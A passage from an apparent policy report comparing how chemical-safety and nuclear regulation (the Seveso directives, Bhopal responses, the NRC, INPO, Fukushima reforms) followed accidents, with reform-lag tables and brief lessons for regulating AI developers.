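| Medicines Act, 1968 (Britain) | Controls on a few products | Thalidomide: about 1,000 infant deaths | Nearly 10 years; 2 years to voluntary review | Created the regime |

The two measures with bills already pending had the shortest lags between disaster and law. This gives only modest support to the advice to draft AI rules before an accident, because Congress passed the 1902 act just as quickly without a pending bill.

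Of the nine measures adopted so far, four probably needed a disaster to exist: the 1902 act, the British act, the reporting system and the 2020 certification law. The two later drug laws, the 1958 act and, less certainly, the Civil Aeronautics Act, which the airlines wanted for their own reasons, needed one only to pass when they did. The Air Commerce Act did not need one. These are judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and the 1938 drug law fits both groups because its new-drug section, which let Kelsey keep thalidomide off the American market, probably needed a disaster to exist. If that section counts as a separate measure, the first group becomes five of ten.

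## Chemical plants: Seveso, Bhopal and the rules on major accidents

Most of the aviation and drug laws followed deaths in the country that passed them, but chemical safety law owes more to accidents abroad. The European Community tightened its rules after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, and a warehouse fire in Switzerland, both outside its territory. The US Congress first required communities to plan for chemical emergencies after the Bhopal leak.

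### Flixborough and the committee on major hazards

On Saturday, June 1, 1974, an explosion wrecked the Nypro chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire, England. It killed 28 workers and injured 36 people on the site and 53 outside it, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. More would have died on a weekday, when the main office block was in use. In March, staff had found that a reactor was cracked and leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They bypassed the reactor with a temporary pipe, and the official inquiry concluded that this pipe had given way.

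Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act two months after the explosion, but it was already considering the bill, which drew on a 1972 report about workplace safety in general. Flixborough had more influence through the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which the government set up late in 1974. The Court of Inquiry's *The Flixborough Disaster* listed questions for the committee and other bodies to consider, including where to put dangerous plants, how to plan for emergencies and whether to license storage. The committee's work led to regulations that required companies to notify the regulator of large stocks of hazardous substances. The regulations took effect in January 1983, eight years and seven months after the explosion.

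### Seveso and the first European directive

On July 10, 1976, a chemical reaction ran out of control at the ICMESA plant in Meda, north of Milan. It released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, over the neighbouring town of Seveso. Nobody died immediately. *The Seveso II Directive* (Wettig and Porter, 1999) reports that the cloud contaminated about ten square miles, that more than 600 people had to leave their homes and that as many as 2,000 received treatment for dioxin poisoning. The company took more than a week to confirm to the authorities that the cloud contained dioxin.

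The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in June 1982, after almost three years of negotiation. A directive sets a common standard that each member state must write into its own law. Governments had until January 1984 to do so, seven and a half years after the accident. Britain complied through regulations dated 1984, according to Hansard (1987), the record of Parliament.

*Control of major accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, from the European research information service CORDIS, also links the directive to two deadlier accidents, at Flixborough and at Beek, a Dutch town where an explosion killed 14 people in 1975. The law was probably named after Seveso, despite the lower death toll there, partly because the cloud settled on people's homes while officials did not know what was in it. Its requirements fit that experience, since companies had to tell the authorities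 what dangerous substances they held, and neighbours had to be told what to do in an accident.

### Which accident led to which amendment

On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. On November 1, 1986, a Sandoz warehouse near Basel, Switzerland, caught fire. Water from the fire hoses carried mercury and pesticides into the Rhine, killing half a million fish but no people.

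Wettig and Porter attribute the directive's 1987 and 1988 amendments to these two accidents. But the European Commission published its proposal for the first amendment in November 1985, a year before the Basel fire, so of the two only Bhopal could have prompted it. The final text, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/216/EEC* (1987), lowered the quantities at which a plant came under the strictest duties. The threshold for methyl isocyanate fell from 1 tonne to 150 kilograms.

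Bhopal's influence on the 1987 amendment is uncertain. The amendment does not mention the disaster, and the 1982 directive already required a review by 1986. The lower threshold for methyl isocyanate would also have made no difference to a European plant like the one in Bhopal, because the 40 tons there were already far above the old threshold.

Basel's influence is easier to trace. Three weeks after the fire, the Council, where member governments vote on laws, asked the Commission to review the rules. The resulting *Council Directive 88/610/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1988) extended the rules to many more stores of dangerous substances, including warehouses with no factory attached. It also required governments to ensure that people living near the most dangerous sites received safety information without having to ask. Member states had until June 1990 to comply.

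In 1996, the Council of the European Union replaced the first directive with *Council Directive 96/82/EC*. According to its preamble, Bhopal and a 1984 gas explosion in Mexico City had shown the danger of putting hazardous sites close to homes. The new directive therefore added controls on land use. Its duties became binding in February 1999, more than 14 years after both accidents.

Another change in the 1996 directive came from the accident reports that the first directive had required governments to submit. Wettig and Porter count about 130 major accidents in the first directive's first decade. Management failures had contributed to more than 90 percent of accidents since 1982, so the new directive required companies to have a written policy for preventing major accidents and, at the largest sites, a safety management system. Like NASA's aviation reports, these records let regulators find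 a pattern that no single disaster would have revealed.

Three more accidents shaped the amendment of 2003:

- In January 2000 a dam at a gold-processing site in Baia Mare, Romania, failed and released cyanide into rivers.
- In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in the Netherlands, killing 23 people.
- On September 21, 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France, killing 31.

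The European Commission proposed widening the directive, citing Baia Mare, Enschede and new studies of carcinogens and environmental hazards. It also considered whether Toulouse called for immediate changes. The final version covered more mineral processing, tightened the rules on fireworks, and added ammonium nitrate that manufacturers had rejected as substandard, the kind involved at Toulouse. Member states had until July 2005 to comply.

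The European Union adopted the current directive in 2012 because of a change in how it classifies dangerous chemicals, not because of a disaster. The directive's lists had to match the new classification. IEMA's *New Seveso law*, a notice from a professional body for environmental managers, adds that the directive also improved public access to information and set stricter standards for inspections.

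### How the European system works

The directive is based on the assumption that a site's danger rises with the quantity of dangerous substances on it. Each listed substance has two thresholds, which for chlorine are 10 and 25 tonnes. Since 1996 the thresholds have applied to the total quantity across the whole area under an operator's control, so a company cannot escape the rules by dividing its stock among small units.

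| Chlorine on site | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 tonnes | Not covered | General workplace and environmental law |
| 10 to under 25 tonnes | Lower tier | Notify the authorities, adopt a prevention policy, publish basic information; normally an inspection every three years |
| 25 tonnes or more | Upper tier | All of the above, plus a safety report, a safety management system and emergency plans; normally an inspection every year |

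A plant with 18 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier. If it also holds other toxic substances, the operator divides the quantity of each by its upper threshold and adds the results. The plant moves to the upper tier if the sum is 1 or more. Suppose it takes delivery of 0.25 tonnes of phosgene, a toxic gas with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes. The sum is

18/25 + 0.25/0.75 = 0.72 + 0.33 = 1.05,

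so the plant is now in the upper tier, although neither substance would have put it there alone.

The operator must then write a safety report. It has to identify the major accidents that could happen and show that the company has taken all necessary measures to prevent them and that the plant's design and maintenance are reliable enough. The operator must be able to prove this to the authorities at any time, so the burden of proof is on the company. The operator of a new plant must submit the report before the plant starts up, and every operator must review its report at least every five years. Wettig and Porter read the directive as requiring officials to decide whether the plant may operate, not just acknowledge the report. These requirements are close to what Stuart Russell wants from AI developers, except that the directive sets no numerical limit on risk.

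The company also writes an emergency plan for the site and gives local authorities the information they need to write one for the surrounding area. The authorities must test their plan at least every three years, unless they have decided the site does not need one. People who might be affected must regularly receive instructions on what to do in an accident.

For sites in both tiers, planners have to consider the distance between dangerous plants and homes when they approve a new plant, a major change to an old one, or new construction nearby. These controls give much less protection to people who already live next to a plant, as many did in Toulouse.

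A company can leave the upper tier by keeping less chlorine on site, which also makes the worst possible accident smaller. But it may then need more frequent deliveries, and the directive does not cover transport. Wettig and Porter acknowledge that moving dangerous substances may be riskier than storing them. *Major accident hazards* (2022), a guide from the Institute for European Environmental Policy, lists military sites, pipelines and radiation hazards among the 1996 directive's other exclusions.

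### The American response to a disaster in India

Union Carbide made the same gas at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. In January 1985 Henry Waxman, who chaired a House subcommittee on health and the environment, accused the company and the government of ignoring warnings about it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*, he cited a company memo, written almost three months before Bhopal, warning that a "runaway reaction" could destroy the storage tanks.

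Americans could still have treated Bhopal as a problem of poor countries. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) quotes a finding that safety procedures at Bhopal were well below those at Institute. After the disaster, the company closed the methyl isocyanate unit at Institute, spent $5 million on safety equipment and reopened the unit in May 1985. A spokesman said the work had made "a safe unit safer", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scores Hurt by Leaking Chemicals*.

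On August 11, 1985, about 4,000 pounds of aldicarb oxime and methylene chloride leaked from the Institute plant. According to the National Academies, 136 people went to hospital and nobody died. Officials told the town's 3,100 residents to stay indoors. The company had improved the unit that resembled the one in Bhopal, but this accident involved different chemicals.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal and 14 months after the leak at Institute. It was part of a bill to renew Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste, and some states and cities already had right-to-know laws. Companies must tell federal, state and local governments about the hazardous chemicals they store, use or release, as Mike Tony explains in the Charleston Gazette-Mail. A company could comply by disclosing a danger without reducing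 it. The act also created local committees to plan for emergencies.

Federal rules to prevent such accidents took longer. The Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990 made companies responsible for preventing accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. They directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require risk management plans, including an estimate of the worst possible accident. They also created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents and required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to issue a standard on process safety.

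OSHA had already proposed that standard in July 1990. An explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers the previous October, so the standard was a response to an American disaster as well as to Bhopal. It took effect in May 1992 and requires companies to study how each process could fail and to review any change to equipment before making it. Such a review might have prevented the Flixborough disaster. The EPA issued its own rule in 1996, but companies did not have to submit plans until June 1999, fourteen and a half years after Bhopal.

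The American thresholds for chlorine are much lower than the European ones, at 1,500 pounds (0.7 tonnes) for OSHA and 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes) for the EPA. A plant with 18 tonnes would come under both agencies' rules. But the thresholds apply only to listed substances, and neither agency had listed the ammonium nitrate that exploded at West, Texas, in 2013.

### What changed in India

Indian officials knew about some of the safety problems at Bhopal. According to the National Research Council, local government was reluctant to enforce stronger standards because it feared losing a large employer. India's first law after the disaster dealt with compensation. In March 1985 Parliament gave the government the exclusive right to represent the victims, as Firstpost reports.

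India's Environment (Protection) Act followed in 1986 and gave the national government broad powers over pollution and hazardous substances. A 1987 amendment to the Factories Act added duties for dangerous processes, and rules on major chemical hazards came in 1989. The list of chemicals reproduced in the Wildlife Institute of India's *Schedule 3* sets a threshold of 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed people at Bhopal. Europe had adopted the same figure in 1987.

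Bhopal did more to change the law than to compensate its victims. In 1989 the Indian government settled all claims against Union Carbide for $470 million, on the assumption that about 3,000 people had died and 100,000 had been injured. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* gives official figures of 5,295 deaths and 573,485 victims in total by October 2022. Divided equally among them, the settlement would come to about $820 each. Other estimates of the deaths are much higher. Amnesty International calculated that 15,000 people died from the gas in later years, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Lessons of Bhopal*.

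In 2010 the Indian government asked the courts to reopen the settlement, after opposing earlier attempts by private parties to do so. The Supreme Court refused in 2023 (*Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation*). About 150,000 victims are still receiving treatment, and a committee found 92 percent of posts vacant in the hospitals that treat them (Sharma, *Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, 2026). Contractors burned 337 tonnes of waste from the factory in 2025, but survivors' groups still want the site cleaned up and a national commission to oversee medical care (IANS, *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice*, 2026). Companies and governments elsewhere learned from the harm done to people who had not agreed to the risk and received little in return.

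### How the measures compare

Lags for European directives end at member states' deadline to comply or, for the 1996 directive, on the date its duties became binding.

| Measure | Already in place or pending | Trigger and deaths | Reform lag | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act, 1974 (Britain) | Bill in Parliament | Flixborough, 1974: 28 | 2 months to passage | Released a pending measure, at most |
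| Notification regulations, 1982 (Britain) | General workplace law | Flixborough | 8 years 7 months | Created the regime |
| First Seveso directive, 1982 | National laws only | Seveso, 1976: none at once | 7½ years | Created the regime |
| 1987 amendment | Review due by 1986 | Bhopal, 1984: thousands | 3 years 10 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| 1988 amendment | Limited rules on storage | Basel, 1986: none | 3 years 7 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
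| Second Seveso directive, 1996 | First directive | Bhopal and Mexico City, 1984 | 14 years | Strengthened an existing regime |
| 2003 amendment | Second directive | Baia Mare and Enschede, 2000; Toulouse, 2001: 54 in all | 5 years from Enschede | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Third Seveso directive, 2012 | Second directive | None | None | Closest to rules came first |
| Right-to-know act, 1986 (US) | State and local laws | Bhopal; Institute, 1985: none | 22 months to passage | Created the regime |
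| Clean Air Act provisions, 1990 (US) | Disclosure and emergency planning | Bhopal | 6 years to signature | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Process safety standard, 1992 (US) | General workplace law | Bhopal; Pasadena, 1989: 23 | 7½ years from Bhopal | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Environment (Protection) Act, 1986 (India) | Air and water pollution laws | Bhopal | 2 years | Strengthened an existing regime |
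| Hazardous chemicals rules, 1989 (India) | General factory law | Bhopal | 5 years | Created the regime |

The third Seveso directive fits the classification badly because no major accident had just happened when governments adopted it, but every kind of accident it covers had happened before.

Seven of the thirteen measures responded at least partly to an accident outside the rule-maker's territory. These foreign accidents were also domestic problems, because Union Carbide made the gas involved in the Bhopal disaster in West Virginia too, and the Rhine carried chemicals from Basel into European Community member states. The record is therefore only partly encouraging about whether countries can learn from one another's disasters.

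### Whether the rules reduced accidents

Nobody can compare accident rates before and after the Seveso rules began. The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) notes that there are no statistically reliable figures from before 1991, seven years after the first directive's deadline. The Commission's own data therefore cannot establish the claim, made in a Commission statement quoted by Magenta (2026) in *Seveso, 50 years on*, that the directive has led to a "significant reduction" in the risk of major accidents.

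The same report counts 421 major accidents between 2000 and 2014, or about 28 a year. The annual number stayed roughly stable while the number of sites grew, which suggests that the accident rate per site fell. But part of that growth came from new countries joining the EU, and the report cautions that there are too few comparable accidents to draw sound conclusions.

More recent figures look better. The European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) gives an average of 22 major accidents a year for 2019 to 2022, but that figure appears to come from dividing all 87 recorded events by four. Only 62 of those events were major accidents, or between 15 and 16 a year. Another 24 were near misses, and one was in neither category.

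Such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If accidents happened independently at the earlier rate, four years would produce about 112, with a standard deviation of about 11. But missing reports could explain much of the fall. The database leaves out accidents still under investigation, and a report can take two years to appear. It shows 24 major accidents in 2021 and only six in 2022, which is consistent with late reporting. Britain, which had 8 percent of the sites, had also left the Union. Hollá and Kočkár, who studied accidents from 2000 to 2023, credit the 2012 directive with a significant reduction, particularly in recent years, but those years have the least complete records.

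The figures for deaths are no more reliable. The 2025 report gives 40 deaths for 2019 to 2022 in its text but 24 in its chart. All but one of the 40 were on site, which is a better sign for the neighbours the directive was meant to protect. Still, disasters like Toulouse are so rare that we can infer little about the chance of another from several years without one.

Inspections provide more direct evidence that the rules have some effect. Between 2019 and 2022, nine member states stopped 67 sites from operating because their precautions were seriously deficient. However, according to the same report, 21 percent of emergency plans for the areas around upper-tier sites had not been tested for more than three years. Governments blamed this mostly on the COVID-19 pandemic.

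American records have a similar gap. Companies first had to send the EPA their accident histories in 1999. These covered only the previous five years, so they include nothing from before the process safety standard. Comparing regulated plants with similar plants outside the rules would help on both continents, but the plants outside the rules do not have to file the same reports.

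## Nuclear power: licensing before accidents, reform after them

The United States began licensing civilian nuclear reactors before any accident at a nuclear power station. President Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 30, 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. A research reactor in Canada had partly melted in 1952, but that accident killed nobody and did not prompt the act. Most later reforms followed three accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

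Congress could act early because the government already controlled the technology. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, explains that a 1946 act had created a virtual government monopoly on atomic energy and kept technical information secret. Companies needed a new law before they could build power reactors, and Congress put safety regulation into that same law. Licensing therefore came with a freedom that companies wanted, whereas it usually restricts what they already do. AI companies already train and sell models without a licence, so a licensing law would restrict them.

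Hiroshima showed that nuclear fission could kill before any reactor accident did. Mattson (2021) notes that a Reactor Safeguards Committee was at work in 1953 with Edward Teller, the physicist who had asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the air. Still, safety was not the main purpose of the 1954 act. Officials wanted American companies to build reactors quickly because they feared that the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first.

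### A regulator that also promoted the industry

The act gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: running the weapons programme, encouraging nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. The AEC licensed each reactor in two steps. To get a construction permit, a company had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant safely at the chosen site. It did not have to submit final technical data until it applied for an operating licence, so construction could start while engineers were still working on safety questions. Commissioner Willard Libby worried more about excessive caution, and warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

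A dispute over a reactor near Detroit exposed the conflict between these jobs. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be confident the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's chairman had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit, on condition that the group resolve the doubts before the reactor ran. They refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan.

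Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law, making its licensing reports public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three changes but gave way because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to the Price-Anderson Act, a bill it badly wanted. The act added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million that private insurers would offer for each reactor. The Detroit reactor had a partial meltdown in October 1966, which injured no one.

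Emergency cooling caused a longer dispute. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that engineers no longer trusted the containment building to hold a melted core. Safety therefore depended on the system that would flood the core with water if a pipe broke. In tests in 1970 and 1971 on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, about 90 percent of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The hearings that followed lasted 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed.

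In 1974 Congress split the AEC and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No accident prompted the change. Critics had long said the AEC had a conflict of interest, but President Nixon asked for a separate agency during the oil crisis, partly to speed up licensing. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of reactor licensing, also dates the turning point in regulatory and political scrutiny of the industry to around 1970, well before Three Mile Island.

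### Three Mile Island

By 1979 American nuclear plants had licences, containment buildings and several layers of backup equipment. Regulators thought a serious loss of cooling water would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe. On March 28 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and this much smaller fault caused a serious loss of cooling water. The control panel did not clearly show what was happening. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

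The containment held. According to Walker and Wellock, less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor, and studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. About 144,000 people temporarily left the area. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson, much as TWA's pilots never heard about United's near miss outside Washington.

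President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It blamed people and institutions more than equipment, and recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept them but gave the chairman more power. The NRC tightened operator training and testing, worked to improve control rooms, stationed at least two inspectors at each site and opened an office to study malfunctions. From November 1980 it also required plans for evacuating people within ten miles of a plant.

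The evacuation rule unexpectedly let state governments obstruct a plant's licensing by refusing to help plan for an emergency. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to operate it. Massachusetts also refused to take part in planning for Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided that it could review a utility's own plan instead, on the assumption that state officials would help in a real emergency, and Seabrook got its licence.

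Utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the years after the accident but finished many others. The NRC paused licensing, then granted a full-power licence in August 1980 and more than 40 others over the next nine years. The lack of new projects also had earlier causes, since utilities had placed their last orders for new plants in 1978.

### How the industry inspects itself

In December 1979, nine months after the accident, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The Kemeny Commission had encouraged the idea. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*:

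1. INPO writes standards with the industry that go beyond federal requirements.
2. Its analysts follow performance data from every plant and send managers a summary twice a quarter.
3. A team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews, usually by 18 to 25 specialists, alternate with smaller visits. The teams include staff from other companies, and they watch operators handle simulated emergencies.
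4. The team scores the plant from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive.
5. INPO checks that the company corrects the problems, and gives weak plants more attention and help. If a company does not respond, INPO can take the matter to its board and then suspend its membership.

INPO's plant evaluations are confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly but also keeps people living near a badly rated plant from learning of the rating. INPO sends the evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, which can raise a company's premiums after a poor one. If a company fails to report a violation of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it.

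American law makes every reactor owner help pay for a large accident at any plant. The commentator Devanney thinks this shared liability explains why the owners created INPO so quickly, and says insurance would be almost impossible to get for a plant outside INPO. AI companies would lack this incentive to create a similar body unless they shared liability too.

INPO reports that the typical American plant is now available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows. But unplanned shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO says it is struggling to meet its target of halving significant equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

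These figures cannot show how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare with. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), an industry report, also credits the NRC and the utilities' own safety culture.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found evidence that changes in ownership also improved safety. When states opened their electricity markets, regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to independent power companies. After the sales, safety improved at those reactors relative to the others. INPO inspected both groups, so its inspections alone are unlikely to explain the difference, though they could have made both groups safer.

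### Chernobyl

The Soviet state designed, ran and inspected its own reactors. The reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lacked Western-style containment buildings, and their power could surge dangerously when they ran at low output. On April 26, 1986, operators who had switched off safety systems for a test lost control of one, and it exploded. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident.

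When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, no general treaty required a country to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident. By September 26, five months later, governments had adopted two treaties. The first requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could affect them, and the second sets out how countries can request and provide emergency help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had texts to work from. Neither treaty regulates how a country designs or runs its reactors.

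Governments adopted a treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in 1994. It took effect in October 1996, ten and a half years after the Chernobyl accident. Members must keep their regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power and submit regular reports for other members to question. The convention sets no penalties for countries that do not comply.

The world's nuclear operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It copied INPO's method of peer inspection, and INPO now runs one of WANO's four regional centres. But WANO does not evaluate plant designs or recommend changes to them, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). That is a serious limit, because design faults made Chernobyl much worse, and the last reactor there kept running until December 2000.

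Chernobyl changed American regulation much less than Three Mile Island had, although it released vastly more radiation. Walker and Wellock note that radioactive iodine levels around Three Mile Island were three times as high after Chernobyl as after the plant's own accident. American companies pointed out that their reactors had a different design and strong containment buildings. These differences were a good reason not to copy Soviet repairs, but they also made the accident easier to dismiss.

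### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan kept this arrangement although it was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences were designed for waves of about 6 metres. The company did not build higher defences.

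On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the backup generators. The cores of three reactors melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, but the evacuation led to many more.

An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. In September 2012, 18 months after the accident, a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, separate from the industry ministry, took over. Its stricter standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to old reactors as well as new ones. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

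The standards and local opposition kept most reactors closed for years. Japan had 54 before the accident and had restarted 14 by the end of 2025. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first since the disaster. Japan has also relaxed one of the reforms, a 2012 law that normally limited a reactor to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years. Since June 2025 operators have been able to exclude some idle time from the count.

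European regulators tested on paper whether each plant could survive earthquakes, floods and a complete loss of power, and experts from other countries reviewed the results. These "stress tests" found improvements to make at nearly every plant. In 2014 the European Union amended its nuclear safety directive to strengthen regulators' independence and require countries to review one another's plants on a chosen topic at least every six years. Member states had until August 2017 to comply.

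In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to be able to keep reactors and spent fuel cool after losing their normal power supply. The industry's programme, FLEX, provides extra sources of power and water, including portable pumps and generators. The NRC made the requirement a permanent rule in 2019. Fukushima's defences had failed against a hazard that had been underestimated, but the commissioners voted three to two to drop a staff proposal to make plants prepare for the larger floods and earthquakes that new studies had found possible.

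An attempt to change international law also failed. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require new plants to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and older plants to be upgraded towards the same goal. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. In February 2015 the members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which the NRC says "does not establish new requirements". The 1986 treaties mainly covered sharing information and providing help, whereas the Swiss amendment could have forced governments to pay for changes to existing reactors.

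### One accident, several national responses

The case studies in *Policy Shock*, edited by Balleisen and colleagues, show that governments respond to crises in widely different ways. Some tighten standards or reorganise agencies, while others make cosmetic changes that hide inaction. Responses to Fukushima covered most of this range, and one country went further and gave up nuclear power.

| Country | Before the accident | Response to Fukushima |
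|---|---|---|
| Japan | A regulator inside the industry ministry | New regulator and standards; gradual restarts |
| Germany | A 2002 phase-out law, which the government had weakened in late 2010 | Closed eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023 |
| France | About three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power | Kept its reactors, with stronger emergency equipment and a rapid-response team |
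| United States | An independent regulator and about 100 reactors | Ordered backup equipment; licensed two new reactors in February 2012 |

Neither Germany nor France faced a tsunami risk like Fukushima's, but they responded differently to the accident because their earlier debates about nuclear power had differed. German parties had argued for decades about closing reactors, and an earlier government had already written a timetable. In Kingdon's terms, Germany had a proposal ready when its government suddenly needed one, weeks before regional elections. France had no comparable plan and depended far more on its reactors.

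Chernobyl had divided countries in a similar way. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, while France kept building new ones. Closing a reactor removes the risk of an accident there, but the closure can harm people's health if coal or gas replaces the reactor's electricity.

### How the measures compare

INPO and WANO are voluntary bodies, but the table includes them because they inspect plants and can put pressure on operators.

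| Measure | Already in place or pending | Trigger and immediate deaths | Reform lag | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 (US) | Government monopoly | None | None | Rules came first |
| Licensing reforms, 1957 (US) | AEC licensing | Dispute over the Detroit reactor | None | Closest to rules came first |
| Creation of the NRC, 1974 (US) | AEC licensing | Oil crisis | None | Closest to rules came first |
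| INPO, 1979 (US) | NRC regulation | Three Mile Island: none | 9 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Evacuation planning rule, 1980 (US) | NRC regulation | Three Mile Island | 19 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Notification and assistance treaties, 1986 | Voluntary guidelines | Chernobyl: about 30 | 6 and 10 months | Created the regime |
| WANO, 1989 | INPO in the US | Chernobyl | 3 years | Created the regime |
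| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Voluntary IAEA standards | Chernobyl | 10½ years | Created the regime |
| Phase-out law, 2011 (Germany) | Earlier phase-out law | Fukushima: none from radiation | 5 months | Closest to released a pending measure |
| Backup-equipment orders, 2012 (US) | NRC regulation | Fukushima | 1 year; compliance due by end of 2016 | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012 (Japan) | Regulator inside the industry ministry | Fukushima | 18 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
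| Amended safety directive, 2014 (EU) | 2009 directive | Fukushima | 6 years 5 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Amendment to the Convention, 2015 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Fukushima | None | No reform |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Japan each had a national licensing system before their accidents, though the Soviet and Japanese regulators lacked independence. The accidents led to new regimes only at the international level, where no country could impose rules on the others beforehand. The American case shows that lawmakers can require a licence before anyone has died, but the AEC's weaknesses show that an early regime may take decades to correct.

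### Faster licensing in 2026

The United States is now rewriting its nuclear rules without an accident to prompt it, this time to make reactors easier to build. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. The order also set an 18-month deadline for deciding on applications to build and run new reactors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). ANS's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the NRC had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more. In September, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

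Some changes use existing evidence. An October rule lets companies rely on tests from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military if they explain any differences that could affect safety. They must still meet the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

The NRC also announced in November that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose independence Congress protected after the Detroit dispute, would concentrate on new designs and important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This narrower role would still cover a design as unusual as the Detroit reactor, but it would give less protection against a fault in a familiar design, such as the valve failure at Three Mile Island.

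A separate 339-page proposal would reduce reporting of non-emergency events and change the rules on earthquake risk (Martucci 2026, *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table*). Reporting fewer events would save time, but the NRC began studying such events systematically only after Three Mile Island, when it learned that other plants had already had similar malfunctions.

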